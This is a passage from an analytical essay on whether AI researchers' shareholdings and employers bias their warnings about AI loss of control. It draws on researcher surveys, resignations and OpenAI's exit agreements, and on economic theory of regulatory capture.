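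Owning shares could also change a researcher's views by directing her attention, as it seems to have done for voters in Israel. If she checks her employer's share price every morning, she will probably read more about its revenue and rivals, and perhaps about security incidents and proposed laws. She might end up more worried or less, and either change could be a reasonable response to what she read. AI researchers already know a lot about the subject, so the effect may be smaller for them than for voters. In the Israeli experiment, the effect on support for peace concessions was larger among people who hadn't recently traded shares. An experiment that gave shares to AI researchers at random would still have to separate this kind of learning from bias.

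The mortgage managers' expertise didn't save them from a large mistake, so we shouldn't assume that AI researchers' expertise will protect them. But we know the managers were wrong because house prices fell, and medical researchers can compare a sponsored trial with independent trials of the same drug. We have no comparable way yet to check a forecast that people will lose control of AI. Even a clear difference in concern between researchers with and without shares wouldn't show which group was closer to the truth.

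## Are researchers in industry and at frontier labs more or less worried than others?

In two large surveys, AI researchers in industry were about as worried about an AI catastrophe as those at universities. We know much less about frontier labs, because neither survey separated their staff from the rest of industry.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers for AI Impacts, a Berkeley research organisation, and asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers to name their biggest worry about AI (*What are AI researchers worried about?*). Bensinger (2021) ran a much smaller survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk, which did include staff at a frontier lab, OpenAI (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*).

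| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues | Bensinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October 2023 | June–July 2024 | May 2021 |
| People invited | Authors who published at six leading AI venues in 2022 | 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers posted online from 2020 to early 2024 | About 117 people working on long-term AI risk |
| Answers | 2,778 | 4,260 analysed | 44 |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% started, 5.3% finished | About 38% |
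| Main question on danger | Probability of extinction or something similarly severe | The one thing that most worries you about AI | Probability of a drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended |

### Similar answers from industry and academia

When Grace and colleagues asked researchers about extinction, the median answer was 5% both in academia and in industry. Each respondent got one of three versions of the question. Half were asked the probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter got the same question with a 100-year limit. The remaining quarter were asked how likely it is that human inability to control advanced AI will cause this outcome, which comes closest to asking about loss of control. The paper doesn't compare academia and industry separately on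 that version.

Respondents also imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divided 100% probability among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The median for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5% in both sectors. Industry researchers were a little more hopeful. Their median was 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia, and 30% for a moderately good one, compared with 25%. Grace and colleagues don't give margins of error for these comparisons, so these differences may be noise.

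Answers varied more with where respondents had studied than with where they worked. On the extinction questions, the median was 10% for those who had graduated in Asia and 5% for those who had graduated in Europe or North America.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL got 3,718 written answers to the question about people's biggest worry and sorted them into categories by hand. Only 3.4% named existential risk. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this proportion was consistent between academia and industry. Neither she nor the main paper gives the figures for each sector.

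The 3.4% also leaves out some people who were worried about loss of control. The coders put another 4.0% of answers under "alignment and control", which covers whether AI will follow human values, and 1.0% under "disempowerment". Together the three categories make up at most 8.4% of answers, or somewhat less if some answers were counted in more than one. That is close to the 8.8% who named misinformation. We don't know whether industry and academia also gave similar answers in the other two categories.

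### Differences these surveys could miss

Two groups can have the same median estimate and still differ a lot. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the average probability given to an extremely bad result was 14%, and 48% of respondents put it at 10% or more. In 2023 the average was 9%, and 38% put it at 10% or more. The median was 5% in both years. If academics had answered like the 2022 respondents and industry researchers like the 2023 ones, a comparison of medians would have shown no difference. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so someone may be able to compare the two groups' averages.

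The UCL result has a different weakness, which is that so few people named existential risk. For two groups of size n₁ and n₂ that both give an answer at rate p, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

About 23% of the UCL respondents worked outside universities and research organisations. At that share, at most about 855 of the 3,718 written answers came from this group, and the other 2,863 from universities and research organisations. With 3.4% of answers naming existential risk, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups is 1.4 percentage points, or about 40% of the rate. Even if the rate were 3.4% in both groups, industry researchers in general could be about 40% more or less likely than academics to name existential risk.

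The real margin is probably wider, because some of the 855 work for governments. Even if all 855 worked in industry, 3.4% would be only 29 people.

Both surveys could also be biased by who chose to answer. Grace and colleagues looked up 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't, and found that the share of industry researchers among respondents was only 61% of the share among nonrespondents. If worried employees were more likely than relaxed ones to ignore the survey, perhaps because they found the subject awkward, industry researchers would appear less worried than they are.

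To reduce self-selection, Grace and colleagues paid respondents $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about extinction wouldn't be especially likely to take part. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people with strong concerns probably didn't dominate the sample. O'Donovan and colleagues paid nothing and got a lower response rate, and they acknowledge that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

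### Are industry researchers more relaxed?

O'Donovan and colleagues did find one sign that industry researchers are less worried. These researchers were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. A financial stake could explain this, but so could daily experience of the technology's limits, or a tendency for less worried people to choose jobs in industry.

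The question also covers every risk from AI, and someone can think the public worries about the wrong things and still be worried herself. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% of those asked said people's concerns about future risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. But 58% of respondents thought an extremely bad result was at least 5% likely, so some must have held both views.

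Industry researchers in the UCL survey were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). This may be because they were more sceptical about very powerful AI. Across the whole survey, 10% of respondents who doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable named hype, compared with 2% of those who thought it was inevitable. People at technology companies may also hear more exaggerated claims about AI.

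Almost no industry researchers named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% of university researchers. If they had named it as often as respondents overall, about 11 would have done so. Of all the results, this one looks most like self-interest, because their employers run the data centres that cause much of this harm. However, O'Donovan and colleagues put worries about electricity and water use in a separate category, and they mention no difference between sectors there.

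The paper gives the same p-value, 0.00002, for its comparisons on hype and the environment and for an unrelated one on privacy, which looks like an error. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups don't really differ.) Recalculating from the rounded percentages and the largest possible group sizes gives different values.

| Main worry | Groups compared | Shares | Printed p-value | Recalculated |
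|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Industry, universities | 7%, 4% | 0.00002 | 0.0003 |
| Environment | Industry, universities | 0%, 2% | 0.00002 | 0.00003 |
| Privacy | People who think AGI is inevitable, people who don't | 5%, 2% | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Jobs | Industry, universities | 9%, 7% | None | 0.05 |

For hype, the combined rate is about 4.7% and the standard error of the difference is 0.82 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 3.6 standard errors, so the p-value is about 0.0003. Rounding explains some of the mismatch, but three different comparisons are unlikely to produce the same p-value, so someone may have copied it by mistake. The conclusions don't change much, since all three recalculated p-values are far below the usual 0.05 threshold.

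The difference on jobs is less convincing. The UCL team used about 50 categories, and testing all of them against sector would produce two or three differences significant at the 0.05 level by chance.

### Should surveys ask for probabilities or worries?

The two teams disagree about how to ask researchers about risk. O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also object that it comes from an organisation that focuses on existential risk, and that asking for a probability of extinction reveals little about how uncertain researchers are or what else concerns them. They present their own figure of 3% as a corrective to the attention given to long-term, speculative risks.

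Grace and colleagues concede that AI experts may lack forecasting skill and that nobody should treat their predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. But they argue that researchers' familiarity with the technology still makes their guesses worth having. Their survey was also broader than the criticism suggests. They asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserve, including deepfakes, inequality and authoritarian control. Respondents also expressed plenty of uncertainty, with 64% giving some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad result.

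Of the eleven scenarios, respondents were most concerned about false information, which 86% thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. A scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce people's role in decisions came tenth, though more than 30% still thought it deserved at least substantial concern. Loss of control therefore wasn't most researchers' main worry in either this survey or the UCL team's, and the two surveys' results are much more similar than their headlines suggest.

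The 5% and 3% figures look similar but measure different things. The 5% is the probability of extinction given by the median respondent in the AI Impacts survey, while UCL's 3% is the proportion of people who named existential risk before anything else. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction, but is certain that AI will spread many lies during elections, might well have named misinformation instead. She would be more worried than the median respondent in the AI Impacts survey but wouldn't be included in UCL's 3%.

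The UCL team is right that wording can greatly affect the probabilities people give. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an extreme case. Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to estimate existential risk from AI in different ways, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude. People who first saw example odds for unlikely events gave much lower estimates.

The AI Impacts answers also look slightly inconsistent. Among people asked about extinction caused by human inability to control AI, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked about extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the narrower event can't be more likely. But different people answered the two questions, and the four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

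A leading question distorts a comparison between employers less than it distorts an estimate of the risk itself. If mentioning extinction adds three points to everybody's answer, both averages rise by three points and the difference between them stays the same. The comparison would be wrong only if the wording affected the groups differently, for example because company employees become more guarded when they see the word "extinction". A probability question also uses every respondent's answer, whereas the UCL comparison depends on the roughly 126 people who named existential risk.

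### Frontier labs are only part of industry

An AI researcher in industry might work on self-driving cars, fraud detection or search advertising, and may have no more to do with training frontier models than a professor does. Mixing these people with frontier lab staff dilutes whatever is distinctive about the labs:

shift in industry average = share of industry respondents at frontier labs × difference between lab staff and the rest of industry

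Suppose one in ten industry respondents worked at a frontier lab and their average estimate was 10 percentage points higher than that of other industry researchers. Including them would raise the industry average by only one point and might not change the median.

The labs have also grown quickly since the surveys were run. Most of Anthropic's current staff joined after 2024, so they couldn't have answered either survey as Anthropic employees. Both teams built their invitation lists from published papers, which leaves out lab researchers whose work stays secret. O'Donovan and colleagues worry that this gap will widen as companies take over more of the research.

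Bensinger's survey covered people closer to the labs, but it was very small. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies long-term AI risk, and he sent the survey to its research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Colleagues shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and two university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. No respondent listed DeepMind as their employer.

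In a later discussion, he broke down the results by employer. On the question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, the average probability of a drastically worse future was about 21% at OpenAI and 80% at MIRI. There are two problems with treating this gap as strong evidence that people at a frontier lab worry less.

The groups were very small. Only 27 respondents named an employer, and five of them worked at MIRI. According to Bensinger's notes, at least six more worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and at least one at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. That leaves at most 15 at OpenAI and Open Philanthropy combined, and he doesn't say how many of those were at OpenAI. A single unusual answer could have changed OpenAI's average a lot.

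MIRI was the outlier, not OpenAI. The median answer was 26% both at OpenAI and among all respondents who named an employer other than MIRI. The larger group includes OpenAI's staff, which makes the two figures more alike, but there is no sign that OpenAI's staff were much less worried than their peers at universities and Open Philanthropy. MIRI's high figure could easily be due to selection, since people who think the danger is severe are more likely to want to work there.

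Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran a similar survey at about the same time without inviting OpenAI or DeepMind, and their respondents were less worried. Their average estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23% and the median was 10%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse. This doesn't show that lab staff made Bensinger's respondents more pessimistic, because the surveys differed in other ways. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in Carlier, Clarke and Schuett's survey worked at MIRI. Their survey also had respondents choose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

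### What people work on

Bensinger's respondents gave much higher probabilities than typical AI researchers. Their median was 30% that the future will be drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended, compared with 5% for extinction in the AI Impacts survey. Part of this gap comes from the wording, because the outcome Bensinger asked about could happen without human extinction. His respondents also all worked on long-term AI risk, and people who have thought more about the subject tend to be more worried.

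Grace and colleagues found a milder version of this among ordinary AI researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median extinction estimate of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. In one table, 71% of the people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad result above 10%. In another, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, which would be impossible if both tables describe the same people.

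As Grace and colleagues point out, we also can't tell whether studying the arguments makes people worried or worried people are more likely to study them.

Comparing average answers from a lab and a university could easily mislead if a larger share of the lab's respondents work on safety. As an invented example, suppose half the respondents from a lab work on safety, compared with one in twenty from universities, and that safety researchers everywhere put the chance of loss of control at 30% while everyone else puts it at 5%. The lab's average would be 17.5% and the universities' 6.25%, even though each kind of researcher gives the same answer in both places. To avoid this problem, a survey would need to compare safety researchers at labs with safety researchers at universities.

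Concern can also differ between groups with different expertise. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 3% for AI experts, 4.75% for experts on existential risk in general, and 0.38% for superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters is much larger than any gap these surveys have found between industry and academia. The difference may reflect forecasting skill, knowledge of AI or what first attracted each group to the subject.

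### None of the surveys measured shareholdings

None of these three surveys reports what respondents owned, so they can only compare employers, and that comparison could easily hide an effect of shares. If a large stake changes people's answers by the same amount wherever they work, and nothing else differs between the sectors, then:

gap between sectors = effect of a stake × (share of industry respondents with a stake − share of academics with a stake)

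Suppose a financial stake lowers a person's estimate of the risk by 5 percentage points, and that 20% of industry respondents and 5% of academics have one. Stakes would then lower the average estimate in industry by 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 percentage points relative to academia. The median in both sectors would probably still be 5%, so comparing medians would not reveal the effect.

A larger gap would be easier to detect, but selection or inside information could also explain it. Financial stakes have also changed since these surveys. The UCL survey closed in July 2024, when Anthropic's shares were still more than two years from trading publicly.

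## What do resignations, forfeited shares and open letters show?

The surveys didn't record what AI researchers own, but a few researchers have shown that they are willing to lose money by leaving a lab. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 expecting to lose most of his family's wealth, and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, two months before his first shares would have vested. Many more people have signed petitions or backed a colleague's warning online, which usually requires them to give up much less.

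### Why giving up money counts as evidence

Coxon wrote in his resignation post that the fears of people building AI were not a marketing stunt, but someone running a marketing stunt would say that too. Giving up money is stronger evidence of sincerity. Economists call this costly signalling, where an act is evidence of a person's motives if someone with different motives wouldn't have found it worth the cost.

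Suppose a researcher expects to gain G in money from warning the public, and has to give up C to do it. She may also care about warning people for its own sake, as much as she would care about receiving V in money. If money is all she wants, she will speak only if G is greater than C. If she also cares about the warning, she will speak as long as G + V is greater than C. The sacrifice therefore separates the two kinds of researcher when:

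G < C < G + V

In the earlier example, a researcher with $10 million in shares could expect to gain about $50 from a public warning. If she had to give up $1 million to issue the warning, the effect on her shares couldn't explain her choice.

A researcher's sacrifice is much stronger evidence that she is sincere than that she is right. Suppose a reader initially thinks she is equally likely to be sincere or mercenary, and that 50 in 1,000 sincere researchers would make the sacrifice, compared with one in 1,000 mercenary ones. Once she has made it, the odds that she is sincere are 50 to 1. But sincere people who are wrong about AI would probably make the sacrifice about as often as sincere people who are right, so the reader has learned little about the danger. Knowing that she is giving her honest opinion is still useful if she has seen evidence that outsiders haven't.

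### What Kokotajlo risked

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 from an AI safety organisation, so he was probably more worried than most new employees. According to a New York Times story reprinted by the NZ Herald, he had once predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. After seeing how fast AI was improving, he put the chance of AGI arriving by 2027 at 50%. He also thought there was a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

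OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused. He told the New York Times that his vested shares were worth about $1.7 million, while Time put them at about $2 million. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the shares had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both his figures are right, losing the shares would have reduced the family's net worth from about $2 million to at most about $300,000.

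He apparently kept his vested shares in the end. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI told former employees in May 2024 that it had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is therefore more accurate in describing him as "risking giving up" millions than people who say he gave them up. He did lose his salary and any unvested shares by resigning.

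How much the sacrifice shows about his motives, though, depends on what he expected when he refused to sign. In LessWrong comments he wrote before OpenAI backed down, he described the shares as equity he "gave up". That makes it very hard to argue that he was warning people to get rich from OpenAI.

Kokotajlo could have had other selfish reasons for refusing to sign. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he wanted to say. Another commenter argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably be ruled out of leading an AI safety organisation, and that Kokotajlo had a decent chance of getting such a job. He now runs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI. So refusing to sign may have helped his career, but he would have had to value that career very highly to give up 85% of his family's wealth for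 it.

The discussion began because simeon_c wanted funders to repay Kokotajlo for some of what he had lost. That may be a good way to encourage people to speak up. But if researchers come to expect such payments, giving up shares will cost them less and we will learn less from it.

If Kokotajlo kept his shares, he may also have more money at stake in OpenAI today than when he left. The company was valued at about $80 billion in May 2024 and $852 billion in its March 2026 funding round, so each share is probably worth much more, even though OpenAI has issued new ones.

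### How OpenAI tied shares to silence

The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing employees show how the arrangement worked:

- A letter told them that they had 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested shares (technically "units" in a holding company).
- The release barred them from making "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. The ban had no end date.
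- They also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except their lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family.
- If OpenAI could establish that they had broken these promises, it could take back the shares they had kept by signing.

The release made exceptions for legally protected activity, such as giving information to a federal agency, and didn't stop anyone from saying that AI in general was dangerous. But a former employee who publicly criticised OpenAI's own safety work could lose shares worth millions of dollars. Someone with Kokotajlo's $1.7 million who saw only a 1% chance of losing it would still face an expected loss of $17,000, or 340 times the $50 gain in the earlier example.

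Vox obtained hundreds of pages of documents about these departures. According to its investigation, reposted by North County Cruisers, OpenAI gave at least two people only seven days to sign, and resisted when employees asked for more time to get legal advice. One former employee hired a lawyer and still refused to sign. The company then told him he couldn't sell his shares in future tender offers. He would still have owned them, but might have been unable to cash them in for years. Vox found that most former employees gave in.

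Altman said he hadn't known about the provision. However, his signature was on holding-company documents from April 2023 that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares, and Gizmodo took the leaked papers to suggest that he knew. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged the provision had existed since 2019 and said the team had noticed it only about a month before Vox's first report.

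OpenAI dropped the policy within a week of that report. It promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. That exception may be why Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) said the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, not all. Vox noted that OpenAI hadn't promised to let critics take part in tender offers. The company said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

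These papers are direct evidence that a frontier lab used shares to discourage criticism, which is a much stronger basis for suspicion than an argument about what shareholders might want. We can't tell from them how many warnings the public missed, because some people who signed may have had nothing bad to say. But we shouldn't have treated the silence of former OpenAI employees between 2019 and 2024 as a sign that they were satisfied, especially since the secrecy clause kept outsiders from knowing who had promised to stay quiet.

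The policy probably had less effect on survey answers, since an anonymous answer is unlikely to damage a company's reputation. It would mostly have made public debate look calmer than private opinion was. Critics who refused to sign could still be under other restrictions. For example, Kokotajlo said he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined.

### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's loss is more certain than Kokotajlo's, but nobody has published its size. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months and that employees had to stay for six before any shares vested. He therefore lost all the shares the company had promised him. The average of $44 million per employee is a poor guide to what such a recent hire's shares were worth.

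He would have had to give up most of those shares whenever he quit. But if he had waited two months, he could have kept the first batch and published the same warning. Someone who mainly wanted money would probably have waited, especially with Anthropic preparing to go public.

His post doesn't mention shares in the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He told Mills about them in an interview the next day, when the post had already gone viral. It therefore seems less likely that he gave them up to make his warning more convincing, though he may have had reason to, since the post had more than 115 million views by the day after he published it and that attention could be worth a lot.

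The same resignation would have cost him less at OpenAI, which cut its waiting period for new employees from 12 months to six in April 2025. In December it told staff it was ending the six-month requirement too, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). How much we can learn from an early resignation therefore depends on the employer's vesting rules.

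Coxon told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he still has shares in OpenAI, his former employer, which could benefit if he damaged its rival. Those shares are an unconvincing explanation of his post, because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He also wrote that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably lower the value of his OpenAI shares.

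He also wrote in the post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, but admit their fears in private. If he is right, the labs' public statements understate how worried their leaders are, which is the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. He added that many people at OpenAI haven't really absorbed the danger. That could be motivated belief, or they may simply disagree with him.

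His sacrifice suggests he reported these conversations honestly, but he may have misjudged his colleagues or talked mostly to people who shared his views. He doesn't seem to have exaggerated to hurt Anthropic. He told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, and he found its safety efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. His complaint was that no company can responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

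### Warnings from people who kept their jobs

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company has no plan yet. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Hubinger kept his job, so he sacrificed far less than Coxon. Still, he said this ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and telling the public that the company has no plan seems unlikely to raise its share price.

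Hubinger may not have risked much by endorsing Coxon's concerns. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes top researchers as so scarce that they have enormous leverage over their employers, with some pay packages reaching hundreds of millions of dollars. Several other Anthropic employees endorsed Coxon's concerns, and the company's leaders have called for the industry to slow down, so employees were unlikely to lose their jobs for agreeing with Coxon.

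The same applies to petitions. Curi reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed one called "Pacing the Frontier". A thousand people would be about a fifth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, and a smaller share if we count the other labs. In the inequality above, C may be close to zero for many signatories, so both sincere and insincere people could sign. The petition does show that publicly stated concern isn't limited to a few executives with billions of dollars in shares. But some people may have signed to please their colleagues, and others may have agreed with it but not wanted their names on a public list.

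On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as evidence that the company will tolerate only so much dissent, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings could make other employees more cautious about what they share.

Kokotajlo helped organise an earlier open letter in June 2024, soon after the dispute over exit agreements. It asked leading AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and to let employees raise safety concerns anonymously. Several OpenAI employees endorsed it without giving their names because they feared retaliation. Anonymity protected their jobs and shares, so signing took little sacrifice and is weak evidence of courage. It is fairly good evidence that they weren't looking for attention, though, because they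 couldn't use their signatures to become famous or get a book deal.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details. This is a fair reason to be less persuaded by their warning but not to doubt their sincerity, since they complained in the letter that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns.

A company's support for a petition is even weaker evidence than an employee's signature. A lab gives up little by endorsing a slowdown in principle as long as nobody is about to make it slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a New York politician who says there is "a long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

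### Who leaves and who stays

Many resignations cost less than they seem to, because the people who leave may already be rich. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), so a few years there could make someone financially secure. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked there for years, and presumably left after their shares had vested. Such a person gives up only future pay, and another employer may replace most of that:

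cost of leaving = value of staying − value of the best alternative

If a researcher gives up $5 million by leaving and can get $4 million elsewhere, she loses $1 million. If she already has $30 million, she may barely notice the loss. So the fact that Kokotajlo's shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth is more informative than their dollar value.

People also resign for reasons unrelated to loss of control. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 because she objected to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News. In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying "the world is in peril". He also wrote that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles really guided its actions. Treating every safety researcher's resignation as a response to loss of control would overstate how many people had quit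 over it.

Leaving a lab doesn't necessarily end a person's financial stake in it. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the labs were overvalued, even though vested OpenAI shares he couldn't yet sell made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth. He was talking about valuations, not safety, but his case shows that people sometimes say things that could reduce their own wealth.

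Resignations can also change the average opinion among a lab's staff. By August 2024, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo described those who had left as "people sort of individually giving up". Suppose the 14 who left had put the risk of losing control at 40% and the 16 who stayed had put it at 20%. The group's average would have fallen from about 29% to 20% without anybody changing their mind. A researcher who surveyed only the remaining staff could mistake the effect of these departures for an effect of owning shares.

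Most lab employees haven't resigned over safety. Some may not believe the warnings, and others may believe them but want the money. A very worried employee may also stay because she believes that careful people should be the ones building AI. Coxon says his former colleagues at Anthropic think this way because they expect nobody else to act responsibly.

Departure dates could help separate these explanations. If unvested shares keep worried researchers in their jobs, their resignations should cluster just after large batches of shares vest. Researchers who stay to reduce the risk have less reason to time their departures this way, though someone who has already decided to quit over safety might still wait a few weeks for the money.

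## What is the regulatory-capture objection, and when does it succeed?

Coxon and Kokotajlo had little money to gain from new AI laws when they resigned, but the companies they left might gain a lot. According to the regulatory-capture objection, labs warn about loss of control to get such laws, so the public should discount the warnings. The economics behind this objection is respectable, but a motive for exaggerating a danger is not a reason to think the danger isn't there.

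### How a rule can help the companies it restricts

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation and benefit from it, rather than being regulated mainly to protect the public. A cash subsidy attracts new companies that claim a share of the money, so an industry with enough political power prefers rules that keep newcomers out. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

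Stigler also showed how a rule that seems to protect the public can benefit a competitor. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. Across the 48 states, weight limits tended to be stricter where the average rail journey was shorter and trucks threatened the railways most.

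Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective in ProMarket faults him for overclaiming. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of Stigler's theory by the economist Sam Peltzman, who thinks a rule can improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Drug companies must prove to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective, which big companies can afford much more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many small banks out of business.

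Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. When Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he was surprised that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly ones. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and make more money when the law closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support the same law because they object to drinking, and their support gives politicians a moral reason to pass it.

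The simplest way for a safety rule to favour large companies is to impose a fixed cost, such as a hypothetical $30 million a year that every AI developer must spend on audits and reports, whatever its size.

| | Incumbent | Entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $30 billion | $60 million |
| Profit before the rule | $6 billion | $12 million |
| Cost of the rule | $30 million | $30 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.1% | 50% |
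| Profit after the rule | $5.97 billion | −$18 million |

The entrant closes or never starts. But the incumbent also loses $30 million, so it gains only if the rule protects more profit than that. If three such entrants would each have taken $20 million a year from the incumbent, the rule protects $60 million and leaves it $30 million better off. If there was only one, the incumbent is $10 million worse off.

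Other costs grow with the number of customers. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, modelled a dominant company with many small competitors. When a rule raises the competitors' costs, they sell less and the market price goes up. The dominant company profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost. If it keeps its output the same, the price rise is:

price rise = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + d ÷ ((1 − m) × s))

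Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer, and m is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities d and s measure how strongly customers cut back and rivals expand when the price rises. Suppose m is 0.6, d is 1, s is 2, and a rule adds $9 to rivals' cost per subscription. The price then rises by $9 ÷ 2.25 = $4, so the dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own cost per subscription. If customers are more sensitive to price and d is 3, the limit falls to about $1.90. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard could shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

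### The case against the labs

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made the accusation in October 2023. According to TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*, he said some large companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. This fits Stigler's prediction that an industry will try to use the state against substitutes for its product, as butter producers did against margarine.

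Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He said the company was responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he may have a financial interest in how governments treat startups.

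He made the fixed-cost argument after Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and audits in November 2026. He wrote that big labs can absorb such costs because each sells a single family of models, but that the approach "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (*AI leaders beg*, Ya Libnan, 2026). Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the big labs may not even need a law. He told the Associated Press that they are building "a wall or a moat" by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

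The objection, as a claim about whether to believe the labs, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rules that the warnings encourage would help the biggest labs, because their competitors would suffer more.
2. The labs know this.
3. This is why they issue the warnings.
4. So the warnings deserve little weight.

### Would the rules help the biggest labs?

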